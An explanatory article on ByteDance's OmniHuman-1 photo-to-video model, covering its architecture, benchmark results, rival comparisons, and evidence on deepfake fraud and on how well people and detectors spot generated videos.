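# OmniHuman-1: ByteDance's photo-to-video model and the deepfake alarm of 2025

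## What ByteDance showed in February 2025

OmniHuman-1 is an AI model that turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person in the photograph talking, singing and gesturing. Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, presented it in a paper submitted on 3 February 2025 and revised ten days later. *OmniHuman-1* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that animates close-ups, half-length portraits and full figures, and links to a web page of sample videos. The public could watch the samples but could not use the model. The samples, which included a lecture by a synthetic Albert Einstein, still set off warnings about fraud and impersonation within days.

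The photograph determines what the person looks like, and the audio recording controls the movement of the lips, face and hands. A user can also add text to guide the action, or supply a video whose movements the person in the photograph copies. OmniHuman-1 does not generate audio, so the voice has to come from another source. On the project page, Lin and colleagues state that the images and audio in the demonstrations came from public sources or generative models.

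Lin and colleagues, by then seven authors, published *OmniHuman-1* in the proceedings of the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025, and the organisers marked the paper as a highlight.

### Face swaps and talking photographs

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Michigan Public (2021) explained the word with a series of TikTok clips in which Tom Cruise seems to perform a magic trick and tell jokes. The clips were face swaps, in which a visual-effects artist used AI to lay Cruise's features over an impersonator's face. The body, the hands, the room and most of the movement came from real footage. A forger who works this way needs a suitable performer and, usually, many pictures of the target.

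Audio-driven animation starts from a still picture and makes the lips, face and gestures follow a sound recording. *InfinityHuman* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from ByteDance and Zhejiang University, describes the aim as turning static portraits into speaking characters. A result that shows a person speaking is a talking-head video, in which the software synthesises the whole moving face. Because there is no underlying footage, a forgery is much easier to prepare, but the software also has more to get wrong. A face swap keeps the real hands from the original video, while a model animating a photograph has to generate the hands, the folds of a sleeve and whatever part of the room a moving arm uncovers.

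Microsoft had already shown VASA-1, a research model that made photographs talk, in April 2024, but did not intend to release it. BGR's *Taylor Swift Singing In Japanese* compared VASA-1 with OmniHuman-1 and found that VASA-1 animated a face, while OmniHuman-1 added gestures and limb movement. ByteDance's researchers had borrowed the layout of the VASA-1 web page and some of its test recordings, which BGR misread as using the model itself as a template.

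### The clips

According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's AI can animate both real people and cartoon characters*, the samples on the project page run from five to 25 seconds, and available memory, rather than the model itself, limits their length. Each clip required one image and one recording, except in the demonstrations that use a driving video. In most clips, the source photograph is the first frame.

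The best-known clip shows Einstein lecturing in front of a chalkboard. *ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 AI Creates Realistic Videos From A Single Photo* (Law, 2025) described a younger Einstein than the familiar one, talking about science. The technology news site TechSpot thought the face was almost perfect but noticed that the hands "twist in odd directions".

Another clip shows a woman giving a TED-style talk that never took place. PetaPixel's *ByteDance’s Deepfake Tool Creates Convincing Videos From One Photo* (2025) found it quite realistic. The photography site was slightly less convinced by a talking head speaking French, which it thought might arouse suspicion on close inspection but could fool someone caught unaware.

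In a third demonstration, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appears to sing, though Law called it rapping. In another, Taylor Swift appears to sing the theme of the anime series *Naruto* in Japanese. These two clips are the most relevant to impersonation because both show a living public figure giving a performance they never gave.

The project page has a section on singing, where the developers say the model handles high-pitched songs and moves the body differently for different kinds of music. VentureBeat also mentioned people playing musical instruments. Playing an instrument is harder to animate than giving a speech, because the fingers have to meet the strings or keys in time with the sound.

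The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua described a scene in which an elderly woman offers a greeting while holding a glass of wine. TechSpot singled out her grip on the glass as awkward.

Other samples animate cartoons, artificial objects and animals. Nobody could mistake these for recordings, and the developers claim instead that the movement suits each figure's style. Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology, mentioned the cartoons only briefly in *ByteDance releases new generative AI model OmniHuman* and focused on the real people and the range of body positions.

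The page also has a group of portrait clips made from test samples in CelebV-HQ, a research collection of face videos. In a few other demonstrations, a video supplies the movement. According to the project page, the model can copy the actions in one video onto the person in a photograph, or use audio and video to control different parts of the body. PetaPixel and TechSpot overstated this ability, reporting that the model can edit existing footage.

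### How the clips spread and what people said of them

The clips spread beyond the project page within a day. On 4 February the account of Gradio, a toolkit for building demonstrations of AI models, posted about them on X and called the results "mindblowing". Business Standard's *What's OmniHuman-1, AI that transforms a single image into lifelike video?* embedded the post the next day. Also on 4 February, a user submitted the paper to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and discuss research, and it became the top paper of the day. The same user commented that "you cannot tell any of these are AI generated". Law's report for the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET included a post from Instagram. By 12 February the South China Morning Post was describing "widespread attention", a phrase that Schonauer's *State of the Art* (2025) repeated in a photography newsletter.

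A visitor to the Hugging Face discussion asked, in Chinese, whether a website with the model's name belonged to the team. The visitor wrote that the site showed ByteDance's videos on its front page among advertising links but could not generate anything. One of the paper's authors replied that the team offered no service and warned of fraud.

TechCrunch, a technology news outlet, gave the strongest verdict on realism. ETCentric's *ByteDance’s AI Model Can Generate Video from Single Image* (2025) quoted its view on 6 February that the model can generate "perhaps the most realistic deepfake videos to date". TechCrunch also judged that OmniHuman-1 clears the uncanny valley, the zone in which an almost human figure makes viewers uneasy, and avoids the usual telltale sign of a deepfake. PetaPixel repeated TechCrunch's word "astonishing", and TechSpot used nearly the same phrase as TechCrunch in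 calling the output perhaps the most realistic to date. Much of the other coverage also relied on a few reports, so the number of headlines overstates how many people had formed their own judgement. ETCentric also quoted VentureBeat, Law credited VentureBeat as a source, and BGR drew on Business Standard.

Tom's Guide's *TikTok parent company just launched stunning AI video generator* described almost perfect lip movements and "remarkably few glitches". Schwartz, in *TikTok owner ByteDance has a new AI video creator*, called the body movements "eerily accurate". BGR found some samples practically perfect but thought the movement in others, especially of the mouth, was clearly AI-generated.

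Reviewers disagreed about the hands. Law said the people in the videos had the right number of fingers, and PetaPixel noted a series of clips in which the subjects talk with their hands, which image generators have long drawn badly. ITC.ua thought the hands had not turned out well, and TechSpot gave two examples of the problem. Both views can be right, since a hand may have five fingers and still bend the wrong way. According to Li and colleagues, hands are a weak point for this whole family of models because they make small, fast movements, which earlier research had neglected in favour of the face, and because viewers quickly notice a wrong finger count or an unnatural joint.

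### What a developer's own samples can establish

If the Einstein lecture looks right from the neck up, the model can make a convincing face from one photograph at least once, even if the clip was hand-picked. That gives some support to warnings about impersonation, because a forger needs only one good clip and can discard the failures.

The samples do not show how often the model produces clips of this quality. The project page would look much the same whether the developers posted their first attempt at each clip or the best of twenty. The portrait clips are slightly better evidence than the celebrity ones because the developers took the source images from an existing test collection rather than searching for flattering pictures one at a time, but they still chose which results to display.

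Lin and colleagues say on the project page that the quality of the video "highly depends" on the quality of the reference image, and PetaPixel advised its readers to use sharp, high-resolution pictures. This is the only weakness the developers stated beside the samples. It affects ordinary victims more than famous ones, because good photographs of Jensen Huang are easy to find, while the only available picture of a private person may be a small, badly lit snapshot. The demonstrations give little idea of what the model would do with such a picture. The developers also claim in the paper's summary that the model handles challenging body positions and the handling of objects, but outside viewers who looked at the wine glass reported that some poses came out wrong. An outsider could have settled both points in an afternoon by uploading a few dozen photographs of varying quality, but nobody outside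 ByteDance had access to the model in February 2025.

Everyone who watched the clips on the project page, or in an article with "AI" in the headline, already knew they were synthetic. Knowing this makes people look for flaws, so they may spot a twisted wrist they would have missed while scrolling through a feed. It also makes the claim that "you cannot tell" impossible to check, because the person making it was not trying to distinguish generated clips from real ones. A proper test would mix generated clips with real recordings of similar people, hide which is which, and count how often viewers mistake one for the other. The claim would hold if viewers did no better than guessing. The press reports of February 2025 describe impressions, and no reporter ran such a test. Einstein would be a particularly poor subject for one, because he died in 1955 and viewers would know that any sharp new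 video of him was fake.

By December 2025, Fortune (2025) described synthetic personas in general as "nearly indistinguishable from real humans". This makes the early enthusiasm seem less exaggerated, but Fortune was judging a year's progress across many tools, so its description does not show that the OmniHuman-1 samples were that realistic in February.

Short clips are also easier for a model than long ones. Li and colleagues explain that methods of this type usually extend a video piece by piece, starting each piece from the last frames of the previous one, so small errors add up. The face drifts away from the photograph, colours shift, and objects in the background move or vanish. A ten-second clip may end before any of this shows. Li and colleagues put OmniHuman's limit at 15 seconds, but The Decoder found 25-second samples on the project page; Li's team may have used a different version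 or setting.

The same paper comes closest to showing less selected output. Six expert raters judged 78 videos from OmniHuman and 78 from InfinityHuman, the newer method that Li and colleagues were presenting. They marked the hands as unacceptable in 41 OmniHuman videos (52.6%) and two InfinityHuman videos. They marked the stability of the image as unacceptable in 64 OmniHuman videos (82.1%) and one InfinityHuman video. The background was visibly distorted in 18 of the OmniHuman videos. The raters called the mouth excellent in seven OmniHuman videos and nine InfinityHuman videos, a negligible difference.

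These figures call for some caution because Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, had trained it specifically to draw better hands, and used only six raters. Their standard prompt for upper-body videos also asked for dynamic, rhythmic hand gestures, and if they used it here, they were testing OmniHuman where it was weakest. But most of them worked at ByteDance and had no obvious reason to disparage a colleague's model beyond the usual wish to beat the previous result. The pattern also matches what the more careful viewers had noticed in February, when TechSpot praised Einstein's face but criticized his hands. The 52.6% figure does not establish the failure rate of the model behind the original demonstrations, but a rate close to that would be compatible with a project page full of good clips if someone had selected them.

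## How the model works and how well it scored

Hands go wrong in these videos partly because a voice recording carries little information about them. Sound determines much of what a speaker's lips do, but almost nothing about the body's position, the background, the lighting or the camera's movement. Earlier developers therefore cropped their videos tightly and discarded clips in which the lips did not match the sound closely enough. Developers who worked from body poses filtered just as heavily, and most of their models could animate only a full figure facing the camera in front of a still background.

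Lin and colleagues argue that this cleaning removed footage a model could have used to learn how people move. They assembled 18,700 hours of video of people, already sorted for picture quality and amount of movement, when most datasets in the field held less than 1,000 hours. Only 13% of it, about 2,430 hours, passed the stricter checks for lip-sync and a clearly visible pose, so the conventional approach would have discarded the other 16,270 hours.

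ByteDance trained OmniHuman-1 on several conditions at once, a method called omni-conditions training. A condition is an input that steers the generated video: text, a reference photo, audio or a sequence of body poses. Footage unfit for one condition can still be used for another. For example, if a woman crosses a kitchen while someone off camera is talking, the clip is useless for learning how lips follow speech, but a caption can describe what she does, and a single frame can serve as the reference photo.

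### From a photo and a recording to a video

Lin and colleagues started from Seaweed, a ByteDance model that could already generate video from text. Seaweed is a diffusion transformer, a neural network that turns random noise into video step by step. During training, developers mix noise into real videos, and the network learns which direction leads back to the clean version. The network works on compressed video, which a decoder later expands into frames.

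ByteDance described a version of Seaweed with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in *Seaweed-7B* (2025), whose contributors include the February OmniHuman paper's five authors. *Seaweed-7B* lists poor fine detail, including small faces, as a limitation. If OmniHuman-1 inherited this weakness, it should be worst in full-figure shots, where the face covers few pixels.

A network called wav2vec first converts the speech audio into numerical features. For each video frame, OmniHuman-1 combines the features of that moment with those just before and after it. The combined features then enter every block of the diffusion transformer through cross-attention, which calculates how strongly each part of the picture should depend on each piece of sound. Because cross-attention covers the whole picture, the rhythm of the speech can influence the hands as well as the mouth.

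Pose information enters the model differently because it already corresponds to locations in the picture. A small network encodes a series of maps marking the body's position, and the model stacks the result with the noisy video like an extra colour layer. A raised elbow on the map therefore lines up with the spot where the elbow should appear.

Many earlier systems processed the photo with a second, trainable copy of the entire network, which took more computing power as models grew. Lin and colleagues run the photo through the same network as the video. They compress the photo, divide it into small units and put these in one long sequence with the units of the video, so the network can relate any part of the photo to any part of any frame. Each unit has a code for its position in space and time, and setting the time part to zero for the photo is enough to distinguish it from the frames.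 This method adds no parameters.

Like other models of this type, OmniHuman-1 extends long videos piece by piece, carrying the last five frames of each segment into the next.

To control how closely the video follows the sound, the model makes two predictions at each step, one with the audio and text and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Lin and colleagues found that strong exaggeration put pronounced wrinkles on people's faces, while weak exaggeration spoiled the lip-sync and made the movement duller. They therefore start with strong exaggeration and reduce it as the noise clears.

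### Three stages of training

Lin and colleagues trained the model in three more stages after Seaweed's general training. In the first, they guided it with only text and photos, so they could include footage with bad lip-sync or a hidden body. They added audio in the second stage and poses in the third.

This order follows two principles. First, a task with a strong condition can benefit from the data of a task with a weaker one. A condition is strong if it leaves little doubt about the movement. A pose sequence, for example, fixes where the arms go, while a caption such as "a man gives a speech" leaves nearly everything open. Second, a stronger condition should get a smaller share of the training, because a network given poses and audio together can work out the movement from the poses and learn very little from the sound. Lin and colleagues therefore halved the share at each step from text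 to photo to audio to pose.

The researchers tested the balance by comparing versions of the model with audio training ratios of 10%, 50% and 100%. Twenty people compared 50 samples without knowing which version produced which video. The 50% version won 69.57% of the overall choices, against 11.59% for the 10% version. It also won 53.62% of the choices for lip-sync, ahead of the 100% version with 30.43%. This supports the central idea well, because the version with the most audio training did not have the best lip-sync. The 100% version also came last for keeping the person's appearance consistent, with 11.59% of the choices.

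The number of votes behind these percentages is uncertain. If all 20 people had judged all 50 samples, there would have been 1,000 votes and no percentage would need a second decimal place. Most of the published figures instead match fractions of 69. The preference for the 50% version is large enough to be credible even with a small sample, but the smaller differences may not be. The study compared versions of one model with each other and did not test whether viewers thought any of the videos were real.

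### The benchmark scores

Lin and colleagues tested OmniHuman-1 on 100 portrait videos and on 269 body videos of 119 people. They sampled the portraits from two public collections, CelebV-HQ, which has varied settings, and RAVDESS, which has indoor recordings of speech and song. The standard procedure is to give a model a picture and the sound from a real video, then score the video it generates.

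The lip-sync score, Sync-C, comes from a network called SyncNet. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) explain in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* that SyncNet measures the distance between mouth movements and sound while shifting one against the other in time. The score is the median distance minus the smallest distance, so a high value means that one alignment fits much better than the others. OmniHuman-1 scored 5.199 on CelebV-HQ and 5.255 on RAVDESS, the best of seven models on both. On the body videos it scored 7.443, against 6.627 for CyberHost, the next best.

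FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, and FVD does the same for video. Lower scores are better. On the CelebV-HQ dataset, a competitor, Hallo-3, had a better FVD than OmniHuman-1, 42.1 against 46.4. OmniHuman-1 did much better than Hallo-3 on RAVDESS, 15.9 against 26.0, which gave it the better average across the two datasets, 31.1 against 34.1. Loopy, an earlier ByteDance model, averaged 32.6.

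Two further scores concern the hands. The first is the confidence score of a program that locates finger joints, a rough measure of whether the hands are recognizable as hands. OmniHuman-1 scored 0.898 and CyberHost 0.884. The second measures how much the joints' positions vary. OmniHuman-1 scored 47.561, nearly double CyberHost's 24.733. This is the clearest advance in the body test, although aimless waving can raise the score as much as well-timed gestures. Neither score can replace human raters, who often rejected OmniHuman's hands in Li and colleagues' study.

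Largely the same ByteDance team that built OmniHuman-1 also built CyberHost and Loopy, its strongest competitors on most of these scores, and created the body test set and both hand scores. The team presumably knew how to run its own earlier models properly, so the improvement over them is believable. But OmniHuman-1 had little outside competition on body video, where the other two systems in the table had lip-sync scores below 1.

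The scores are also weaker evidence than their three decimal places suggest. Quignon and colleagues warn that FID and FVD can be biased on small samples, by which they mean tests with a few hundred to a few thousand videos. OmniHuman-1's lead over Loopy in FID on RAVDESS, 16.970 to 17.017, is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the FVD average could change with a different selection of clips.

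According to Quignon and colleagues, SyncNet's results vary with image quality, brightness and the way the mouth is cropped. Generated videos have sometimes scored well above real ones, so the score cannot be a straightforward measure of realism. *Live Avatar* (2025), a paper on a competing system, adds that models can raise such scores by exaggerating lip movements. OmniHuman-1's score of 7.443 is good evidence that its mouth movements track the sound, but a viewer might still find them overdone.

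Lin and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the International Conference on Computer Vision on 22 October 2025. Conference reviewers assess the method and the reported tests, but they do not normally rerun a company's model.

### What version 1.5 changed

In *OmniHuman-1.5*, Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to make the gestures fit the meaning of the words. One language model that can process images and sound describes the character, the speech and the mood, and another turns the description into a schedule of actions. In one example, a character who talks about eyeliner applies it, which version 1 had failed to show.

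The audio also has its own branch of the network, alongside those for text and video, replacing the cross-attention in version 1. Training no longer uses the reference photo. Jiang and colleagues argue that models like version 1 learn to reproduce the photo exactly somewhere in the video, which restricts movement. They trained on the real first and last frames of clips instead. When someone uses the model, the photo takes the place of the last frame, and the video moves toward it without ever reaching it.

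The training set was somewhat smaller, at 15,000 hours, and 70% of it lacked usable lip-sync, so the developers still relied on footage that others would have discarded. The table compares results on the same 269 body videos. The CyberHost figures come from the first OmniHuman paper. OmniAvatar and MultiTalk are competing models from 2025.

| Model | Lip-sync (higher is better) | Hand movement (higher means more) | FVD (lower is better) |
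|---|---|---|---|
| CyberHost | 6.627 | 24.733 | 28.003 |
| OmniAvatar | 6.589 | 56.574 | 43.998 |
| MultiTalk | 6.868 | 62.753 | 32.783 |
| OmniHuman-1 | 7.443 | 47.561 | 27.031 |
| OmniHuman-1.5 | 7.243 | 72.113 | 27.642 |

Version 1.5 moved the hands far more than version 1 but scored slightly worse on FVD and on lip-sync, as measured by SyncNet. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, 40 people compared the new way of feeding in the photo and sound with the one from OmniHuman-1. Participants reported lip-sync faults in 21% of cases for the old method and 3% for the new one, and unnatural movement in 39% and 25% respectively. These clips came from a harder set of 150, including singing, cartoons and animals, so the study does not strictly contradict the scores.

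### Tests by rival developers

Companies that sell competing models have run their own comparisons, usually by asking people which of two videos they prefer. In *Kling-Avatar*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Kuaishou, which competes with ByteDance in short video, tested their model against OmniHuman-1 in September 2025. Three people judged each of 375 samples, and the majority decided whether Kling-Avatar was better, worse or the same.

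The reported score is (G+S)/(B+S), where G is the number of samples on which Kling-Avatar was better, B the number on which it was worse, and S the number of ties. A score of 1 is a draw. Kling-Avatar scored 1.77 for lip-sync and 2.39 overall, which would mean winning about 70% of the samples if there were no ties.

The lip-sync ratio was 3.90 in Kuaishou's favor for Chinese speech but exactly 1.00, a tie, for English. Kuaishou had an incentive to report an advantage, so the tie is one of the more trustworthy results in the paper.

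Ding and colleagues say that OmniHuman-1 did not accept text prompts, although ByteDance had trained the research model with text. They also describe it as one of the leading systems on the market. They may therefore have tested a commercial version with fewer controls than the research model, so their figures may not apply to the model behind the February demonstrations.

*JoyStreamer* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) compared a model of the same name, from the Chinese retailer JD, with OmniHuman-1.5 on 96 cases, each with a picture, a recording and written instructions. People preferred JoyStreamer in all five categories, including lip-sync and visual quality. The choice of cases favoured JoyStreamer, because many of the instructions called for complicated actions or camera movements, which it was designed to handle. The paper reports that OmniHuman-1.5 did not show a person eating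 chocolate or climbing a ladder when instructed to, and that it often added unrequested camera movements.

A separate test used 90 simpler cases and automatic scores. JoyStreamer scored higher on lip-sync, 5.57 to 4.31, while OmniHuman-1.5 scored higher on hand movement, 48.41 to 32.15. Wang and colleagues had deliberately restrained the movement of JoyStreamer, their own model, for this test. That explains its lower hand score and may have raised its lip-sync score, since SyncNet is sensitive to head angle. OmniHuman-1.5 had scored 7.243 for lip-sync on ByteDance's body videos. With such a large difference between test sets, lip-sync scores from separate papers cannot be compared.

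The largest of these comparisons comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models. In *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 508 pairs of pictures and speech recordings and collected 33,051 votes from people who had passed a qualifying test. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. OmniHuman-2.0, ByteDance's newest version, came first with 1236.7, Meituan's own model came second with 1068.1 and OmniHuman-1.5 came fifth with 880.6. In direct comparisons, OmniHuman-2.0 beat Meituan's model 75.3% of the time. This result deserves more weight than a developer's victory in its own test because Meituan had no interest in putting a competitor first.

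The video that viewers prefer is not necessarily more faithful to the person in the photo. Cai and colleagues noticed that OmniHuman-2.0 seemed to sharpen faces and hair beyond the original picture, and suspect voters liked the added detail. This explanation favors Meituan, whose model stayed closer to the photo, but it is plausible. Cai's team also found exaggerated mouth shapes in selected clips from both OmniHuman versions.

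Meituan's model ranked second, but experts who watched its videos at half speed found mismatched lips in 82.5% of them. Cai and colleagues reported this check only for the current and previous versions of their own model, so there is no equivalent figure for OmniHuman-2.0.

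## Fraud and impersonation: the warnings and the evidence

People who warned about OmniHuman-1 in February 2025 assumed that it would make it easier for criminals to convince viewers that a fake video was real and get them to send money. Preference tests don't measure this, because their viewers know that both videos are synthetic and only pick the better one.

PetaPixel warned that political operators could try to sway voters by faking an endorsement or smearing an opponent, and that criminals could steal money by posing as someone the victim trusts. The site did not mention sexual imagery, an obvious use for a model that animates a stranger's photograph. Sexual deepfakes can hurt the person they depict even when every viewer knows they are fake, so evidence about whether people can spot fakes matters a great deal for assessing fraud but little for assessing this harm.

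### From one photograph to a theft

PetaPixel did not spell out how a better research model leads to more fraud, but the reasoning behind such warnings runs roughly like this:

1. A forger needs only one photograph of the target, and most people have one online.
2. Other software can clone the target's voice, which supplies the recording that OmniHuman-1 needs.
3. The model moves the hands and body along with the speech, so viewers lose a familiar sign of fakery, the talking face on a motionless body.
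4. Criminals can therefore impersonate more people at less cost.

The claim about photographs is sound, within the limits on picture quality that ByteDance admitted, but it was already true before February 2025. For *TalkingHeadBench*, a collection of videos for testing deepfake detectors, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) animated portraits with six generators that researchers had published in 2024 with free code. They made nearly 8,000 videos and threw out about 63% of them, mostly for flaws such as warped backgrounds. A forger can throw out failures too, so criminals with some technical skill could already make a stranger's photograph talk before OmniHuman-1 added body movement and gestures.

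Fraudsters can deceive people with a cloned voice and no video, which weakens the case for alarm about video. AARP, an American organisation for older people, lists distress calls in a cloned voice among the AI frauds reported to the FBI. A caller who imitates a grandchild in trouble does not need OmniHuman-1. Video might still persuade someone who would doubt the voice alone.

Adding gestures removes one sign that a video is fake but introduces another, flawed hands. In the study by Li and colleagues, expert raters rejected the hands in about half of OmniHuman's videos. But a forger can avoid the problem by cropping the picture at the chest.

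A video clip now costs little to generate. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, timed three freely available video models on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A five-second clip took 33 minutes with the slowest model and three minutes with the fastest. Generating all 1,626 of their clips took about 440 hours of chip time, an average of 16 minutes each. That expense is trivial compared with even a modest theft. OmniHuman-1 could not have lowered anyone's costs in February 2025, because nobody outside ByteDance could run it.

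The argument also overlooks that a fake has to work in the situation where the criminal uses it. OmniHuman-1 turns a finished recording into a finished clip. Such a clip suits an advertisement or a faked endorsement, which thousands of people watch but cannot interact with. A criminal could play the clip in a video call, but could not use it to answer an unexpected question.

### The $25 million video call

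PetaPixel illustrated the danger with the case of a finance worker who paid criminals HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) after a virtual meeting with a deepfake impersonator. Xiong and colleagues cite the same case and add that the impersonator posed as the company's chief financial officer.

PetaPixel's February 2025 article dated the fraud to "February", which suggests it happened that month. It happened in early 2024, a year before ByteDance presented OmniHuman-1, so the criminals must have used something else. The case is good evidence that a deepfake can persuade an employee to make an enormous payment. It also suggests that criminals did not need OmniHuman-1's realism, at least when the request seemed to come from a senior colleague whose instructions the victim was used to following.

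Most criminals who pose as a boss or a supplier do not use video. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which an impostor uses email to redirect a company's payments. Losses totaled $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Email fraud costs almost nothing and already works, so a video generator would need to offer criminals some advantage over it.

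### What the FBI counted

The same report contains the newest official figures on AI and fraud, which cover 2025, the first year for which the FBI published any. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. The complaints were 2.2% of all those received, and the losses were 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The $893 million is the total for complaints that the FBI tagged with AI, a descriptor it can attach to a complaint about any type of crime. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the tagged complaints are those that contained references to AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the uses of AI that the FBI described, which include fake social-media profiles, voice clones, forged identity documents and video. The total doesn't show how much of it involved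 deepfake video.

The count could be too low or too high. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI acknowledged it may be too low. An obvious reason is that victims who never realised a video was fake would not mention AI. But someone who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even though the thieves used no deepfake.

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. A model like OmniHuman-1 is best suited to this kind of fraud, because a clip of a celebrity recommending a scheme can serve as an advertisement. Losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, against $20,699 for all complaints, but investment fraud of every kind averaged about $118,000. The higher average for AI-related complaints may therefore reflect the type of crime rather than any advantage AI gave the criminals.

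Older people seem to have borne about the same share of AI-related losses as of losses overall. AARP puts their AI-related losses at $352 million, 39% of the AI-related total, while people aged 60 and over bore 37% of all losses reported to the FBI.

The figures are even less useful for measuring the other harms. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual pictures of the victim, but that total combines cases involving generated pictures with cases involving real ones. A faked political endorsement usually wouldn't cost anyone money, so a tally of financial losses would miss it.

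Surveys by companies that sell protection are even weaker evidence. Jumio, which sells identity checks and profits when people worry about impersonation, polled the public about deepfakes in May 2024, nine months before OmniHuman-1 appeared. Respondents to any such survey can also report only the fakes they noticed, so the results leave out the ones that fooled them.

### Why a video rarely identifies its maker

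The FBI's tables of crimes and losses have one line for AI and none for particular products, so they cannot show whether any version of OmniHuman was used in the crimes. The suspicious website that used OmniHuman's name in February 2025 may have deceived people about the model, but the model itself was not involved.

Linking a particular fraud to OmniHuman would usually require evidence from outside the video, such as a suspect's computer, an account record or a confession. A visible watermark helps only while it remains in the picture. In *Veritas*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2025) cropped the watermarks out of AI-generated faces they had collected from social media to test their detector. Anyone who posts a clip can do the same. Social-media platforms also often compress or resize uploads.

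Subtler traces may point to a component that several products share. Many video models end with a decoder, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels. In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) checked which decoders seven recent generators used and found that FantasyTalking, OmniAvatar and Phantom-14B all relied on the one from Wan 2.1, an open model. An investigator who recognised that decoder's pattern would still have to work out which of at least three generators made the video.

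Software can learn to identify the model that generated a video if it has enough labelled examples. *HumanForge* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides 18,849 synthetic videos labelled for this purpose, 2,721 of them audio-driven. Its list of generators does not include OmniHuman, so software trained only on this collection would have no examples of ByteDance's model to compare with a suspect clip.

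### How well people can tell

In the most relevant experiment on viewers, Shykula and colleagues focused on videos of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They took 271 real videos, had a language model describe each one, and used the descriptions to generate matching fakes with seven video models. For some fakes, they also gave the video model the first frame of the real video. About 118 student volunteers then each judged 30 silent, five-second clips.

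The viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. On two other collections that include face swaps, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes, and their accuracy on real videos was similar. The newer fakes were therefore harder to spot, and the difference can't be explained by viewers being more inclined to trust any video.

Viewers in a study by Shykula and colleagues identified 52.6% of the fake videos as fake. The researchers describe this as near chance and subtitled their paper *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, which overstates the result. People who couldn't tell the difference would call real and fake videos fake equally often, but these viewers called only 24.0% of the real videos fake. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 64% of the time.

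That accuracy is still far too low to protect anyone. If a person this accurate watched 1,000 clips, ten of them fake, they would catch about five of the fakes and wrongly flag about 238 real clips. Only about one in 50 of the clips they flagged would be fake.

Unlike a typical fraud victim, the volunteers in the experiment knew that some clips were fake. The clips were silent, so the volunteers could not notice lips that failed to match the words, but they also did not hear a familiar voice that might have persuaded them. The seven generators did not include OmniHuman, and none of the clips was audio-driven.

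In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) report a smaller study in which 87 people watched 18 real and 18 generated clips of historical footage, film and natural scenery. Average accuracy was 60%. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a model had generated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. The 79% is limited evidence that people can spot OmniHuman's videos, which also start from a still image, because it rests on six clips and the study did not test talking heads.

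### How well programs can tell

A detector gives each video a score, and its operator decides how high the score must be before a video counts as fake. Researchers usually summarise performance with the AUC (also called AUROC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

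A detector with a high AUC can still be useless in practice. Xiong and colleagues tested seven detectors, including DeepFake-Adapter, on talking-head videos. DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99 on videos that the generator AniPortrait had made from audio. When set to wrongly flag one real video in 100, it caught 58% of these fakes. When set to wrongly flag one in 1,000, it caught 6%, or about nine of 146.

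In an extreme case, a detector might score 99% of real videos below every fake and the remaining 1% above every fake. Its AUC would be 0.99, because it would get 99 out of 100 comparisons right. But to flag only one real video in 1,000, the operator would have to set the threshold among those high-scoring real videos, above every fake, so the detector would catch no fakes.

Platforms need such strict thresholds because most of what people upload is genuine. If a service checks a million real videos, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 are wrongly flagged, and a 0.1% rate still means 1,000.

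The 6% figure is fragile, though. Xiong and colleagues used 1,600 real videos for training and testing together, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 allows one false alarm at most. A single odd recording can raise the threshold and sharply lower the score. In another test, DeepFake-Adapter caught 83% of AniPortrait's audio-driven fakes at the same strict setting, even though it had not trained on that generator. The best detector, TALL, caught all of them in the original test, but it caught only 48% of the fakes from EMOPortraits when both the generator and the people were new to it.

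OmniHuman is not among the eight generators Xiong and colleagues used. They chose the six core generators partly because the code was public, and added Hallo3 and MAGI-1 to test unfamiliar models.

Detectors improved quickly in late 2026. In September, Shykula and colleagues reported that nine recent detectors had AUROCs between 44.0% and 69.7% on their public-speaking clips. One of them had scored 94.3% on an earlier collection but scored 49.8% on these clips. In November, Yermakov and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the September paper, reached 95.8% on the same clips with a detector called TwinD.

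Yermakov and colleagues changed the examples used to train their detector, TwinD. Older detectors mostly learned from face swaps, which leave traces where the generated face joins the real frame. A fully generated video has no such join, so the researchers passed real frames through the compression and decoding stage of a video model and put some of the original pixels back. The resulting images look almost identical to the originals but carry the decoder's traces, which TwinD learns to recognise. The researchers also blended altered copies of frames into the originals to teach TwinD the signs of pasting.

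| Test material | Best earlier detector (AUROC) | TwinD (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 collections | 87.4% | 96.3% |
| TalkingHeadBench | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| DF26 public-speaking clips | 87.6% | 95.8% |

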